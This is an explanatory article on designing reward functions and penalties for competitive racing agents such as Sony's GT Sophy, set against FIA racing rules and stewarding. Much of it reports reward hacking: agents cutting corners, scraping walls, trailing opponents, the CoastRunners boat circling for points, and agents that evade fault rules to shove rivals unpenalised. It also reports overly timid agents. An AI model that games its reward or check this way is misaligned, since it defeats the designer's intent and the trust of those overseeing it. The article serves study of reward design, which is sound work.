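# Specifying Aggressive but Rule-Abiding Behaviour for Competitive Autonomous Agents

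## What racing rules demand and how racing agents are built

Autonomous racing is a branch of robotics and artificial intelligence in which computer programs, called agents, drive cars or fly drones around a course as fast as they can. Much of the early work had a single agent race against the clock. Head-to-head racing is harder because the agent must also overtake opponents and defend its position, within rules that human racers wrote for each other. To specify that behaviour, a designer has to turn "race hard but fairly" into something a computer can optimise.

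The two simplest specifications both fail. An agent whose only goal is to win has no reason not to push rivals off the road or weave down the straight in front of them. An agent whose only goal is to avoid contact will back out of every contested corner and let the whole field past. Sony AI, a research company within the Sony group, met both failures within weeks in 2021 with GT Sophy, its agent for the Gran Turismo racing games. Peter Wurman, who led the project, described what happened in a Digital Trends interview, *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer sportsmanlike conduct*. Two weeks before a match against four of the world's best players, the team learned that GT Sophy was too aggressive and would not be allowed to race. The team adjusted it in a hurry, and GT Sophy then lost because it was too timid, in the view of Wurman's colleague Michael Spranger.

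*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that GT Sophy lost the July match to the human team by 86 points to 70 and won the October rematch by 104 to 52. Between the matches, GT Sophy's developers changed its training regime, neural network size, some of its rewards and its practice opponents, so the scores cannot show how much of the gain came from better-judged aggression.

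Human racing drivers are also expected to be aggressive while following the rules. The *Driving Standards Guidelines* (2026) for Formula 1, issued by motorsport's world governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), list "hard and competitive racing" as an aim alongside safe and fair racing.

### Track limits, conduct and custom

Racing has three kinds of rules. Track limits define where a car may go, rules of conduct define how a driver may treat other cars, and customs that nobody has fully written down supplement both. Racers call all of these together sportsmanship or racing etiquette.

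Chapter IV of the FIA's *Appendix L to the International Sporting Code* (2026) is the written code of driving conduct on circuits. Drivers must keep to the track unless they have a justifiable reason to leave it. The white lines along the edges count as track, but the kerbs outside them do not, and a car has left the track once no part of it touches the track. The driver may rejoin when it is safe, provided they gain no "lasting advantage" from leaving.

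Given a definition of the track limits, a computer can check most of this from the car's position, but definitions differ. Gran Turismo, as Wurman and colleagues describe it, treats a car as off course when three or more tyres are out of bounds, and often counts kerbs and other tarmac beyond the edge as in bounds. A car with one tyre on the white line and three outside it can therefore be legal for the FIA and off course in the game, while a car wholly on a kerb may be in bounds in the game and off the track for the FIA. An agent that learns to use all the space one definition allows will break the other.

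"Lasting advantage" is less precisely defined, and drivers have exploited this. At the 2025 Mexico City Grand Prix, four cars reached the first corner side by side, and nearly a quarter of the field left the track in the opening corners. Hunt (2026), in *Beyond the grass*, a commentary on a Formula 1 fan site, quotes George Russell's complaint that three drivers had cut the corner, kept their positions and gone unpunished. Russell said they had braked too late and avoided the consequences by driving across the grass. Under the FIA's 2026 guidelines, a car that leaves the track while defending a place, and rejoins still holding it, has generally gained a lasting advantage, but in a first-lap scramble it is hard to say who is defending.

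On the eve of the 2026 race the stewards, the officials who judge racing incidents, announced that every car would count as both attacking and defending through the first six corners of the opening lap. A driver who ran off the track there and stayed ahead of a car close behind risked a penalty unless he gave the place back by a stated corner. The stewards would decide what counted as close, so even the most geometrical part of the rules depended on human judgement.

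Conduct rules mostly concern the attacker, the car trying to pass, and the defender, the car ahead trying to keep its place. Under the FIA's code, the defender may change direction only once to protect its position. A defender that has left the racing line, the fastest path through the corner, and then moves back towards it should leave at least one car's width between itself and the edge of the track on the approach. The code also forbids deliberately crowding another car off the track or making any other "abnormal change of direction". A driver about to be lapped must let the leaders by at the first opportunity. Causing a collision can bring penalties up to disqualification.

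Software can count changes of direction, but judging which ones are abnormal, or who caused a collision, is harder because the article doesn't define "abnormal" or what counts as causing a collision. For Formula 1, the FIA supplements the article with tests of relative position, such as whether an attacker on the inside has its front axle level with the defender's mirror, but these are guidelines, not regulations.

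Unwritten customs cover what the written rules leave out. When Gran Turismo Sport was released, its makers required players to watch videos on sportsmanship before racing online, and Kotaku Australia describes these as covering both the written rules and a kind of social contract on the road. For example, a Digital Trends guide for players says that an attacker pulls out to one side and flashes its headlights to announce a pass, and the car ahead should then give it some room, while probably driving harder to keep the place. In the Digital Trends interview, Wurman mentions a norm against blocking a "legitimate" passing opportunity and complains that such rules are full of fuzzy words that were hard to program. His colleague Spranger also used the language of custom, promising that the finished agent would try to overtake but would not "divebomb" anyone, which means braking very late and lunging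 down the inside.

Racing customs can become written guidance. Formula 1 drivers asked for written guidance at a briefing in 2021, and the FIA produced it for the following season. An attacking driver on the inside now loses the right to room if the car has "dived in", but the stewards still decide what counts as diving.

### What stewards do

A steward is a human judge who reviews racing incidents and gives penalties. In Formula 1, the FIA's *Sporting Regulations* (2026) let stewards decide whether to investigate an incident. Stewards impose a penalty only if it is clear to them that one driver was "wholly or predominantly to blame". They can then choose from penalties ranging from a reprimand or a five-second time penalty, through a ten-second penalty, a compulsory drive through the pit lane and lost places on the next starting grid, to suspension from the next event.

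The FIA's *2026 F1 Penalty Guidelines* (2026) suggest which penalty to give for a collision. The baseline for causing one in a race is ten seconds, or five if there are mitigating circumstances. An apparently deliberate or reckless collision calls for a ten-second stop in the pits or a time penalty of more than thirty seconds, plus four points on the driver's record. A touch or "kiss" with no obvious effect on the race may go unpenalised.

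Stewards therefore cannot judge an incident from the contact alone. The FIA's driving guidelines list ten questions for them to consider about how it unfolded. These include whether the move was late or "optimistic", what each driver could reasonably see or anticipate, whether anyone tried to avoid the collision, whether anyone came off the brakes just to get alongside first, and whose tyres were older. Two equally hard bumps at the same corner can differ on nearly all of these points.

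Garry Connelly, who chairs the Formula 1 stewards, makes the same point in the FIA's *Guiding principles* (2025). Incidents that look alike on television often turn out to differ when the stewards review telemetry, radio messages and camera footage that the public never sees, and the stewards are more lenient about multi-car incidents early in the first lap. Drivers and teams have also pushed for case-by-case judgement. According to *FIA reveals tweaks to F1 2026 driver guidelines after Qatar meeting*, critics had accused stewards of treating the guidelines as gospel, and the FIA revised them for 2026 to allow more flexibility and common sense. The change is probably an improvement for human drivers, but it makes the guidelines harder for engineers to copy into software.

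Racing tolerates small contact partly because cars run within inches of each other. Wurman and colleagues note that a little unintentional contact is common and that racers accept it. Often no single driver is mostly at fault, and often nobody loses anything. Tolerance also has a competitive reason, though the guidelines only hint at it in saying that overtaking "should be incentivized". If the attacker lost ten seconds for every touch, a defender could hold a place by making contact hard to avoid.

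Gran Turismo's *Time Penalty System Update Notice* (2018) introduced up to four marked lines on each track where a penalised car slows down automatically and cannot accelerate again until it has served its time. Meanwhile, the game makes the car a "ghost" so that other cars cannot collide with it. In the races against GT Sophy, penalised cars had to slow to 100 km/h there. At the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, a car travelling at 100 km/h loses more than 55 metres every second to a rival at full speed.

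In ordinary online races the game's software also decides who deserves the penalty, and this has proved the harder part. In *Online Penalty Adjustments Notice (20 March)* (2020), Gran Turismo's developers announced that they had changed the algorithm for light contact. Three years later, a TechRadar reviewer complained in *A year on, Gran Turismo 7's penalty system is still fundamentally broken* that the successor game's penalties seldom worked as intended. That is one player's opinion, but it may help explain why human stewards judged the GT Sophy races.

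### Learning to race and planning to race

Engineers build racing agents in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation and acts, and a formula called the reward function gives it a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the function that maps its observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected long-run sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less.

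GT Sophy's policy, for example, was a neural network that received the shape of roughly the next six seconds of track and the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars. Ten times a second, it output one number for steering and another for throttle or brake. A second neural network, the critic, learned to estimate the future reward that would follow each action, and training pushed the policy towards actions with higher estimates. The agent learned to take corners this way, without explicit instructions. It could get round the track after a few hours and beat 95% of the human players in a reference set within a day or two. Its lap times kept improving by tenths of a second for more than a week after that, over 45,000 hours of simulated driving in all.

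The discount factor affects how well an agent learns to follow the rules, because it shrinks penalties that arrive late. The October version of GT Sophy used γ = 0.9896. At ten steps a second, an event about six and a half seconds away counts half as much as one happening now, and an event a minute away counts about 0.2% as much. A penalty applied after stewards had finished deliberating would hardly affect what the agent learns. To discourage a bump, designers have to penalise it at, or very near, the moment it happens, before any steward has ruled on it. The game gave GT Sophy's designers only a flag for contact, with no indication of fault, and they eventually chose to penalise every collision, whoever caused it.

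An agent pursues only what its designer writes into the reward function. Researchers call it reward hacking when the agent scores well through behaviour the designer did not want. This requires no cunning or ill will, because trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, and a long enough search tends to find any gap between the reward function and the designer's intention. Corner cutting is the clearest example in racing. If the reward is based on distance gained along the centre line of the track, an agent can score very well by driving straight across the grass of a chicane (a tight left-right kink), so GT Sophy's designers had to withhold that reward whenever the car was off course. The Mexico drivers who kept their places by driving across the grass exploited a similar gap, intentionally or not.

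In planning, engineers instead write a mathematical model of the car, and a program searches for the best trajectory over the next few seconds. The program chooses steering, throttle and brake commands that maximise progress (or minimise time) subject to constraints: the car must obey the model's physics, stay within its tyres' grip, stay between the edges of the track, and keep at least some distance d from each opponent's predicted position. In a version called model predictive control, the program carries out only the first small part of the plan, measures where the car has ended up, and solves the problem again.

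A rule can then be added as another constraint, which an engineer can read, test and correct without retraining anything. This is useful to anyone accountable for the car's conduct. However, someone must write every rule as an exact condition, and whether a move was "optimistic" is hard to express as an inequality. An optimiser also satisfies a constraint only as written, so if the rule requires a gap of one car's width, the optimal plan may well leave exactly that.

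Planners also depend on the accuracy of their models. Wurman and colleagues point out that a small modelling error can be catastrophic at the limit of friction, and that opponents add to the difficulty because the program must keep predicting what they will do and adapting to it. In 2021 the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for full-sized driverless cars, replaced its planned head-to-head race with time trials and simple obstacle avoidance.

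J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who was not part of the Sony project, said in Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022) that automated vehicles at the time tended to combine learned perception and prediction with physics-based optimisation for choosing the path. He took GT Sophy as one data point against the assumption that path planning must be physics-based. However, GT Sophy raced in a simulator, where it had access to the load on each of its tyres and the exact position of every nearby car.

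### Why racing is not like chess

Before GT Sophy, the best-known successes of game-playing AI came in games such as chess and Go, and their methods carry over only partly to racing. A chess program cannot break the rules, because the software accepts only legal moves. Wurman told Scientific American that most games define the rules through the environment itself and protect the players from each other. Gran Turismo simulates a shove into a rival's door as faithfully as a clean lap. It slows a car down after an offence but does not prevent the offence, so the agent has to restrain itself.

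In racing, unlike in chess, one competitor's mistake can also lead to a penalty for another. Suppose a human driver, nervous about a difficult corner, brakes a fraction of a second earlier than the agent behind would. The agent runs into the back of the car, and the stewards penalise the agent. An agent that has practised only against copies of itself will never have met that early braking, so it needs to learn to leave a margin for other people's mistakes, which it can't learn from opponents that never make them.

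A collision can set back both cars. Sony's match gave the eight finishers 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If the two leaders collide and drop to the back, they take 3 points between them instead of 18, and the other cars gain the difference. With people aboard, a collision risks much more than points. But a collision doesn't always harm both cars equally. A light bump at the wrong moment can spin the car in front while the car behind drives on, and an agent that practises for thousands of hours has every opportunity to discover this.

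## Rewarding speed and position, and the shortcuts agents find

An agent can find shortcuts even before it meets an opponent. Wurman and colleagues built GT Sophy's reward function as a weighted sum of eight terms and tuned the weights by hand for each track. Three of the terms penalised contact with other cars. The other five covered progress along the track, leaving the track, touching walls, sliding the tyres and gaining on opponents. Some of these make the agent fast or competitive, and the rest are meant to stop it from collecting reward in unintended ways.

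### Progress instead of lap time

The obvious way to reward speed is to give the agent a fixed penalty for every step until it finishes, so that the fastest lap has the smallest total penalty. This gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from, because it never finishes and so receives the same penalty whatever it does. A draft of the GT Sophy paper, quoted in Nature's *Peer Review File*, reported that an agent trained this way did not learn to complete the track.

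Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a substitute for an earlier Gran Turismo agent. At each step they projected the car's position onto the centre line of the track and rewarded the agent for the distance gained since the last step. GT Sophy's designers adopted this progress reward:

R(progress) = l′ − l

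Here l and l′ are the car's distances along the centre line, in metres, before and after the step. At ten steps a second, an agent driving at 200 km/h receives a reward of about 5.6 per step, and one driving at 300 km/h receives about 8.3. The agent gets this feedback within a tenth of a second instead of at the end of a lap.

Rewarding progress along the track only approximates rewarding a fast lap, because the rewards over a full lap add up to the length of the lap however slowly the agent drives. Driving faster earns more only when later rewards are discounted or training runs end after a fixed time. Fuchs and colleagues argued that the approximation is close when the discount factor is high enough, and their agent beat the fastest of more than 50,000 human players, by 0.15 seconds in one setting. However, discounting also gives the agent too little reason to brake, because braking reduces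 progress immediately and the benefit comes a few seconds later.

Measuring progress along the centre line also distorts the reward. A car on the inside of a bend follows a shorter path than the centre line, so it earns more than a metre of progress for each metre driven. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used the same reward, notes that this favours shorter paths. This does little harm within the track limits, because good drivers also use the inside of corners.

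### Cutting corners

If a hairpin's centre line is a half-circle with a radius of 30 metres, following it means driving about 94 metres, while cutting straight across the grass means driving 60. An agent rewarded only for progress along the centre line gets credit for 94 metres either way, and gets it sooner by cutting across.

Withholding the progress reward off course, as GT Sophy's designers did, doesn't remove the incentive entirely. Suppose that cutting a chicane forfeits 100 metres of progress and saves two seconds. If the agent then drives down the next straight at 80 metres per second, it covers 160 metres in the time it saved. Wurman and colleagues added a penalty to discourage cuts that could bring a very large gain in position:

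R(off course) = −(o′ − o) × v²

The variable o is the total time the car has spent off course, in seconds, so o′ − o is the time spent there during the latest step, and v is the speed in km/h. For the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, they replaced v² with v. Cars went markedly faster there and the corners were particularly easy to cut, and the designers wanted to stop the penalties from exploding in size. They then doubled the linear penalty in the difficult first and final chicanes. For one full step off course, before weighting, the penalties come to:

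| Speed | Distance in 0.1 s | Squared penalty | Linear penalty | Linear, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km/h | 5.6 m | 4,000 | 20 | 40 |
| 300 km/h | 8.3 m | 9,000 | 30 | 60 |

A weight scales a whole column but can't change the ratio within it. Going from 200 to 300 km/h multiplies the squared penalty by 2.25 and the linear one by 1.5. Very large penalties also make the critic's training unstable. The critic learns by correcting its errors in predicting future reward, and an occasional penalty in the thousands produces a very large error, so the designers capped the size of its corrections.

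The linear form also has a weakness. Time multiplied by speed is distance, so the penalty is 3.6 for every metre driven off course, at any speed. An agent that crosses the same patch of grass faster gets the same penalty and saves more time. This may be partly why the penalty was doubled in the chicanes. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) nevertheless used the linear form on all three tracks in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, where their agent drove from camera images and beat the best human lap times.

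To measure what the penalty contributes, Wurman and colleagues trained agents without it on another track, Lago Maggiore. Averaged over five training runs, the lap time rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%. The slower laps are odd if cutting corners saves time, and the paper doesn't explain them. Perhaps Maggiore has few corners worth cutting, and the penalty mostly helped the agent learn a precise line.

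Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) reports the opposite effect on lap time at Sarthe, where an agent trained without the penalty lapped faster by ignoring the track limits, though the game would have given it a 28-second penalty for doing so. A designer who had tested only at Maggiore could easily have concluded that agents gain nothing by cutting corners.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote the reward functions, and some agents again gained an unfair advantage by illegally cutting corners. The researchers therefore added time spent off course to their measures of good conduct. The reward functions for these agents probably did penalise leaving the track, since all 200 of the generated functions that the researchers classified contained some penalty for it. But a penalty deters a shortcut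 only if it is larger than the reward the agent gains by taking it.

According to the same paper, Sony AI tightened the rule in a later GT Sophy reward function. The off-course penalty now grows with the time any single tyre spends off course, whereas the 2022 agent could put two tyres off course without penalty.

### Leaning on the walls

The agent that Fuchs and colleagues trained found a different shortcut. Without a penalty for touching walls, it did not brake for sharp curves and instead scraped along the wall to get round them. A fixed penalty for contact did not solve the problem. Depending on the penalty's size, the agent either ignored it or avoided it by braking to a standstill and staying there.

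What worked was a penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, and therefore to its kinetic energy. Under a fixed penalty, a driver who brakes late and scrapes the wall gently loses as much as one who hits it flat out, so braking a little earlier earns nothing until the car misses the wall altogether. Under the speed-based penalty every bit of extra braking helps, and the agent can improve gradually. GT Sophy's wall term has the same form as its usual off-course term:

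R(wall) = −(w′ − w) × v²

where w is the total time the car has spent touching a wall.

Fuchs and colleagues attributed the agent's reluctance to brake to discounting, but hitting a wall can also save time. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes its wall penalty as preventing the agent from learning this shortcut. In Gran Turismo 7, Vasco and colleagues added a wall penalty to stop their agent from using walls to change direction quickly.

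Simulators can also permit steering that no real car could manage. In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026) trained a small-scale car to race without a map. They point out that a simulator that advances in discrete steps may let the steering jump instantly from one extreme to the other. Agents that learn to use these jumps slalom rapidly down the track, and their steering becomes unstable on a physical car. Penalising these reversals and changing how the agent experienced crashes removed the slaloming. The Gran Turismo 7 agent had similar penalties, including one for changing the steering sharply one way and then sharply back on the next step.

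Sivashangaran and colleagues did not explicitly penalise crashes. A crash only ended the agent's chance to earn more reward, which they argue avoids making it too cautious. This approach relies on the agent having plenty of future reward to lose. The agent crashed 15,747 times in 20 million training steps. It then drove a physical car 12% faster than a human demonstration on tracks it had not trained on.

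Some unexpected techniques are good driving. GT Sophy's designers penalised tyre slip on two of their three tracks, because a sliding car is harder to control and the penalty helped the agent learn. In *Race to Recovery* (2026), small cars on a slippery surface were rewarded for progress and penalised for leaving the track, with no preferred driving style. They learned to drift through corners. A slip penalty would have discouraged this, although the paper describes drifting as the fastest technique on such a surface.

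### Following instead of passing

The progress reward does not depend on race position. An agent doing 200 km/h in second place earns the same 5.6 per step as a leader at the same speed, and overtaking puts that reward at risk. Wurman and colleagues found that when an opponent was fast enough, GT Sophy would learn to follow it and collect large rewards without risking a catastrophic collision.

To make passing worthwhile, they added a term modelled on the one in Song, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. That earlier agent learned to drive alone before it met opponents, and overtook five of the game's built-in cars about as well as an expert human player. For each nearby opponent, the term is:

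R(passing) = d − d′

where d is the distance along the centre line from the agent to the opponent before the step, and d′ is the distance after it. The distance is positive when the opponent is ahead and negative when it is behind. The agent therefore earns reward while it closes on a car in front, and goes on earning while it pulls away from the car it has passed. It loses the same amount whenever the opponent gains on it, which also encourages it to defend. GT Sophy's designers added up the term over opponents no more than 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, counting a step if the opponent was in range at either end of it.

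If only gains counted, an agent could slow down, let its rival through, pass again and repeat this for the rest of the race. Counting losses closes the loophole. Suppose the opponent starts 10 metres ahead. When the agent passes and builds a 10-metre lead, d goes from +10 to −10 and the rewards total 20. If the opponent passes back and restores the original gap, the rewards total −20, and the two sums cancel. The same holds for any number of steps, because each gap in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

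(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = d₀ − dₙ

Only the first gap and the last remain, so a sequence of passes that ends where it began earns nothing.

The passing term made a large difference. In races between teams of four cars, against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, the full agent's team averaged 19.73 points and a version trained without the term averaged 14.88. This was the biggest drop among the four changes tested, one of which was removing the special practice at slipstream passing. If these races used the same scoring as the match against humans, each offered 39 points, and the team's share fell from about half to 38%.

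However, the cancellation is exact only if the agent values present and future rewards equally. With GT Sophy's discount factor, a loss of 20 that comes ten seconds later counts as only about 7 when the agent decides whether to pass. A pass that the opponent soon reverses is therefore still worth about 13 to the agent. This gives the agent a reason to pass immediately even if it won't keep the place, but no reason to let a rival through on purpose, because then the loss would come first.

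GT Sophy behaved much like this. Wurman and colleagues report that it took the first opportunity to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving its opponent enough room to use the slipstream and pass back. It also fought to pass opponents who were about to slow down for a penalty, when a human might have waited for an easy pass. They describe these as weaknesses in strategy and don't trace them to the reward function, but discounting would produce the same pattern.

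J. Christian Gerdes, who refereed the paper for Nature, made a related criticism of the July version. In the race on the Seaside track, three GT Sophy cars ended up close together and fell behind the rest until one broke free. Gerdes blamed training that rewarded passing over a short horizon. Passing and defending slow both cars, he wrote, so an experienced racer won't fight over seventh place, but will follow the car ahead to catch the pack and plan a pass for later. Gerdes inferred this explanation from a chart, without seeing video of the incident. If he was right, training meant to stop the agent from following too much had left it unable to follow when it should.

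The cancellation is also weaker at Sarthe, where the designers switched off the passing term in the first and final chicanes so that the agent could not earn it by cutting them. An agent overtaken in either chicane would lose no passing reward, but could then earn some by retaking the place on the next straight. Wurman and colleagues do not report that GT Sophy exploited this, and slowing down to be overtaken would have reduced its progress.

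### The boat that kept circling

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the route and earn none directly for completing the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it often caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

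The boat gained points with every circle and lost none for returning to where it had started. Under a progress reward, the same circle would have earned roughly zero, because the boat would have lost on one side of the lagoon the progress it made on the other. On a closed circuit, the only loop that earns progress is a complete lap. If the targets had not reappeared, the agent could not have kept earning points by circling, though it might still have made slow detours to collect them.

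DeepMind (2020) used the boat to illustrate a general result about shaping rewards, which an agent receives along the way to a goal. These rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each reward equals the discounted value of some function of the new situation minus that function's value in the old one. For the gap to an opponent, the potential-based reward would be d − γd′, where d and d′ are the old and new gaps and γ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum of these rewards, the intermediate gaps cancel exactly.

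GT Sophy's designers had good reason to use d − d′, which is not potential-based. If following a fast opponent is the best policy under the progress reward alone, adding a potential-based term can't make overtaking better. Their version differs from the potential-based one, d − γd′, by −(1 − γ)d′, which is positive whenever the opponent is behind. The agent therefore receives a small extra reward at every step for being ahead of a nearby rival. This extra reward makes passing worthwhile, but it also encourages the agent to pass too early.

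### Where the reward and the race part company

In most of these cases, the agent exploits a situation where the measured quantity stops tracking the race result. Distance along the centre line tracks the result well only while the car stays on the road, and it never reflects the order of the cars. Hitting targets correlates with finishing the course only among players who would have finished anyway. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking in similar terms. The proxy reward tracks the true objective over one range of behaviour, but pursuing it makes the system do worse at the true objective outside that range. A designer who tests a reward function only on ordinary laps is therefore testing it where it is least likely to fail.

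If bouncing off a wall produces a faster lap and the game does not penalise it, the reward and the official result agree, but the game permits something that racing would not. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, makes a similar distinction between agents that exploit a training signal and agents that break the intended constraints of their environment. The boat belongs to the first group and the instant steering reversals to the second. A more accurate measure of the race result would have stopped the boat's shortcut but not the wall-riding, which designers have to prevent by changing the simulator or forbidding the behaviour separately.

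Laidlaw proposes balancing the reward against staying close to a reference behaviour. With human racing as the reference, this would probably have prevented most of the tricks described here, but it might also have made GT Sophy slower. Igor Fraga, a champion player who raced against it, said the agent took lines through corners that human players had never realised were possible.

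## Penalising contact when fault is hard to assign

The passing term gave GT Sophy a reason to fight for position but did not discourage it from hitting other cars. If GT Sophy taps a rival from behind and the rival spins, GT Sophy is not penalised for the time the rival loses, and it earns passing reward as the spinning car drops behind it. The designers therefore needed a separate penalty for contact, although the game gave them no data on who was at fault.

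### One penalty for every contact

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the search for this penalty. The team began with the simplest version, penalising the agent whenever it touched another car. In early tests against some of the best racers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo, the agent was sometimes too cautious. It braked while being overtaken, braked too early when following another car, and gave way when rivals came near. Opponents who noticed could have exploited this by driving at the agent.

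The agent received a penalty for collisions that its opponents caused as well as for its own. It couldn't stop a rival from swerving into it, so it could avoid those penalties only by keeping its distance, even where a steward would have penalised the rival.

To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. When it met human players or the game's built-in cars, it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove round alone. This was a sensible way to maximise its reward, because on an empty track it could collect nearly all of the progress reward with no risk of contact.

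In Nature's peer review file, one referee suggested cutting the discussion of etiquette because it seemed to mean only that certain collisions were not allowed. The team replied that this was not strictly true, and that an agent penalised too strongly avoids passing and gives up its driving line to get out of the way.

### Trying to assign fault

The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. One option was to train a classifier on collisions labelled with the car at fault, if any, but the team did not have enough of them. Alisa Devlic, one of the researchers, recalls in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) that they had neither precise rules nor a dataset to learn from.

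More labels might not have been enough. Training would have rewarded the agent for any harmful contact that the classifier missed, and the agent would have had thousands of hours to find some.

Without a classifier, the team wrote rules by hand, using the few examples it had and conversations with stewards who judge esports races. It tried several versions, and each time the agent found ways to hit an opponent without being penalised.

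Sony AI does not list these loopholes, but one could arise if a rule held the car behind responsible for any contact. An agent could get its nose just ahead of a rival's and then steer across the rival's path. If they touched, the agent would avoid the penalty because the rival was the car behind. If human drivers seldom do this, the rule would look accurate when tested on recordings of human races.

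A week or two before the July 2021 match, the team tested its latest agents against Polyphony Digital's drivers. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked too aggressively when opponents tried to pass. The team was told that the organisers would throw such agents out of the real event. Wurman and colleagues report that, across their experiments, as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

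Sony AI later described these agents as crashing into opponents "on purpose", but reward hacking of this kind needs no intent.

### The penalty as a price

A small example with invented numbers shows why better-targeted penalties can produce a more aggressive agent. Say that a clean pass is worth G to the agent, that an attempt leads to contact with probability p, and that a penalised contact costs C. The reward function penalises a share q of all contacts. If contact also ruins the pass, the expected gain from an attempt is

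(1 − p)G − pqC

and staying behind earns nothing. The agent should attempt the pass when

p < G / (G + qC)

If G = 10 and C = 90, an agent penalised for every contact (q = 1) attempts passes with less than a 10% chance of contact. If a fault rule penalises only one contact in five (q = 0.2), the threshold rises to about 36%. It rises because the average penalty per contact falls from 90 to 18, while winning is worth as much to the agent as before.

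Some of that change is desirable, because the agent should not be penalised for other drivers' mistakes. However, q falls below 0.2 during training, because the agent influences what kind of contact it has and training reinforces the kinds that carry no penalty. As q falls towards zero, the threshold rises towards 100%.

A shove may also gain the agent the place. If the pass succeeds whether or not the cars touch, its expected gain is G − pqC, and the agent should attempt it whenever p is below G/(qC). This threshold is about 56% when q is 0.2. When q is below about 0.11, the attempt has a positive expected gain even if contact is certain.

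The designers could raise C to compensate. With q at 0.2, a penalty of 450 would bring the first threshold back to 10%. But the agent would then receive that penalty whenever it was wrongly found at fault, which would give it a strong reason to avoid those situations altogether. An agent that had found a loophole would still receive no penalty.

A small extra penalty for every contact works better. The table adds one of 15, again an invented number, and assumes that contact ruins the pass:

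| Penalty scheme | Highest chance of contact the agent accepts |
|---|---|
| 90 for every contact | 10% |
| 90 for one contact in five | 36% |
| 90 under a fault rule the agent has learned to evade | 100% |
| 15 for every contact, plus 90 for one in five | 23% |
| 15 for every contact, plus 90 under a rule the agent evades | 40% |

The extra penalty limits the damage when the fault rule fails. It has to exceed the gain from a successful shove, which is 10 here. If the penalty were only 5, an agent that evaded the fault rule could shove its way past and still gain 5 overall.

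The same penalties affect a defending agent. Suppose it loses 10 points for giving up the place, but the attacker may run into it if it holds its line. If the penalty for any contact is 90 points, the agent should hold its line only when the chance of contact is below about 11%. If the penalty is 15 points when the attacker causes the contact, that threshold rises to about 67%. A single large penalty therefore restrains the agent when it attacks but lets rivals bully it when it defends. A small penalty for all contact, with a larger one for fault, allows the two cases to be treated differently.

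### The terms GT Sophy raced with

In the week that remained, the team changed its training settings, trained a new batch of agents and tested them to choose the best. According to Sony AI, the main change was to the reward function, which now combined a small penalty for any collision with larger penalties for especially bad ones.

The first term is the any-collision penalty:

R(any collision) = −max cᵢ

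Here cᵢ is 1 if the agent is in contact with opponent i at the end of the step, and 0 otherwise. The penalty uses the maximum of cᵢ over all opponents, so touching two cars at once brings the same penalty as touching one. It doesn't depend on who was at fault or how hard the contact was. The agent receives a reward ten times a second, so leaning on a rival for half a second brings a larger total penalty than a brief tap.

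The second is the rear-end penalty:

R(rear-end) = −Σ cᵢ × aᵢ × ‖vᵢ − v‖²

The variable aᵢ is 1 if opponent i is farther along the centre line than the agent, and 0 otherwise. The velocities of the opponent and the agent are vᵢ and v, so the last factor is the square of the difference between them. If the agent runs straight into the back of a car that is 5 metres per second slower, the term is −25 before weighting, and if the difference is 10 metres per second, it is −100. The squared form encourages the agent to brake even when it can no longer avoid the collision, much as the speed-based wall penalty did.

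Wurman and colleagues added this term because bumping a car from behind was one of the more common ways to make an opponent lose control and to earn a penalty from the stewards. The term is a crude test of fault because it penalises the agent even when the driver ahead brakes unexpectedly, but not when the agent swerves into a car slightly behind it.

The third term, the unsporting-collision penalty, covers some of those swerves:

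R(unsporting) = −max uᵢ

On a straight, uᵢ is 1 if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes opponent i. In a curve, it is 1 for any collision with that opponent unless the opponent rear-ended the agent. Otherwise it is 0. The team used this term only at Sarthe, where the high speeds made it particularly hard to train the agent to avoid collisions. Raising the any-collision penalty there had made the agent drive very timidly.

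The rule for curves penalises the agent for any contact except being hit from behind. If a rival dives down the inside and hits the agent's door, the agent is penalised, although stewards might well blame the rival. This makes the rule less accurate but harder to exploit. The earlier rules failed by excusing too much contact. If an agent is going to search for a rule's mistakes, occasionally penalising it wrongly may be better than wrongly excusing it.

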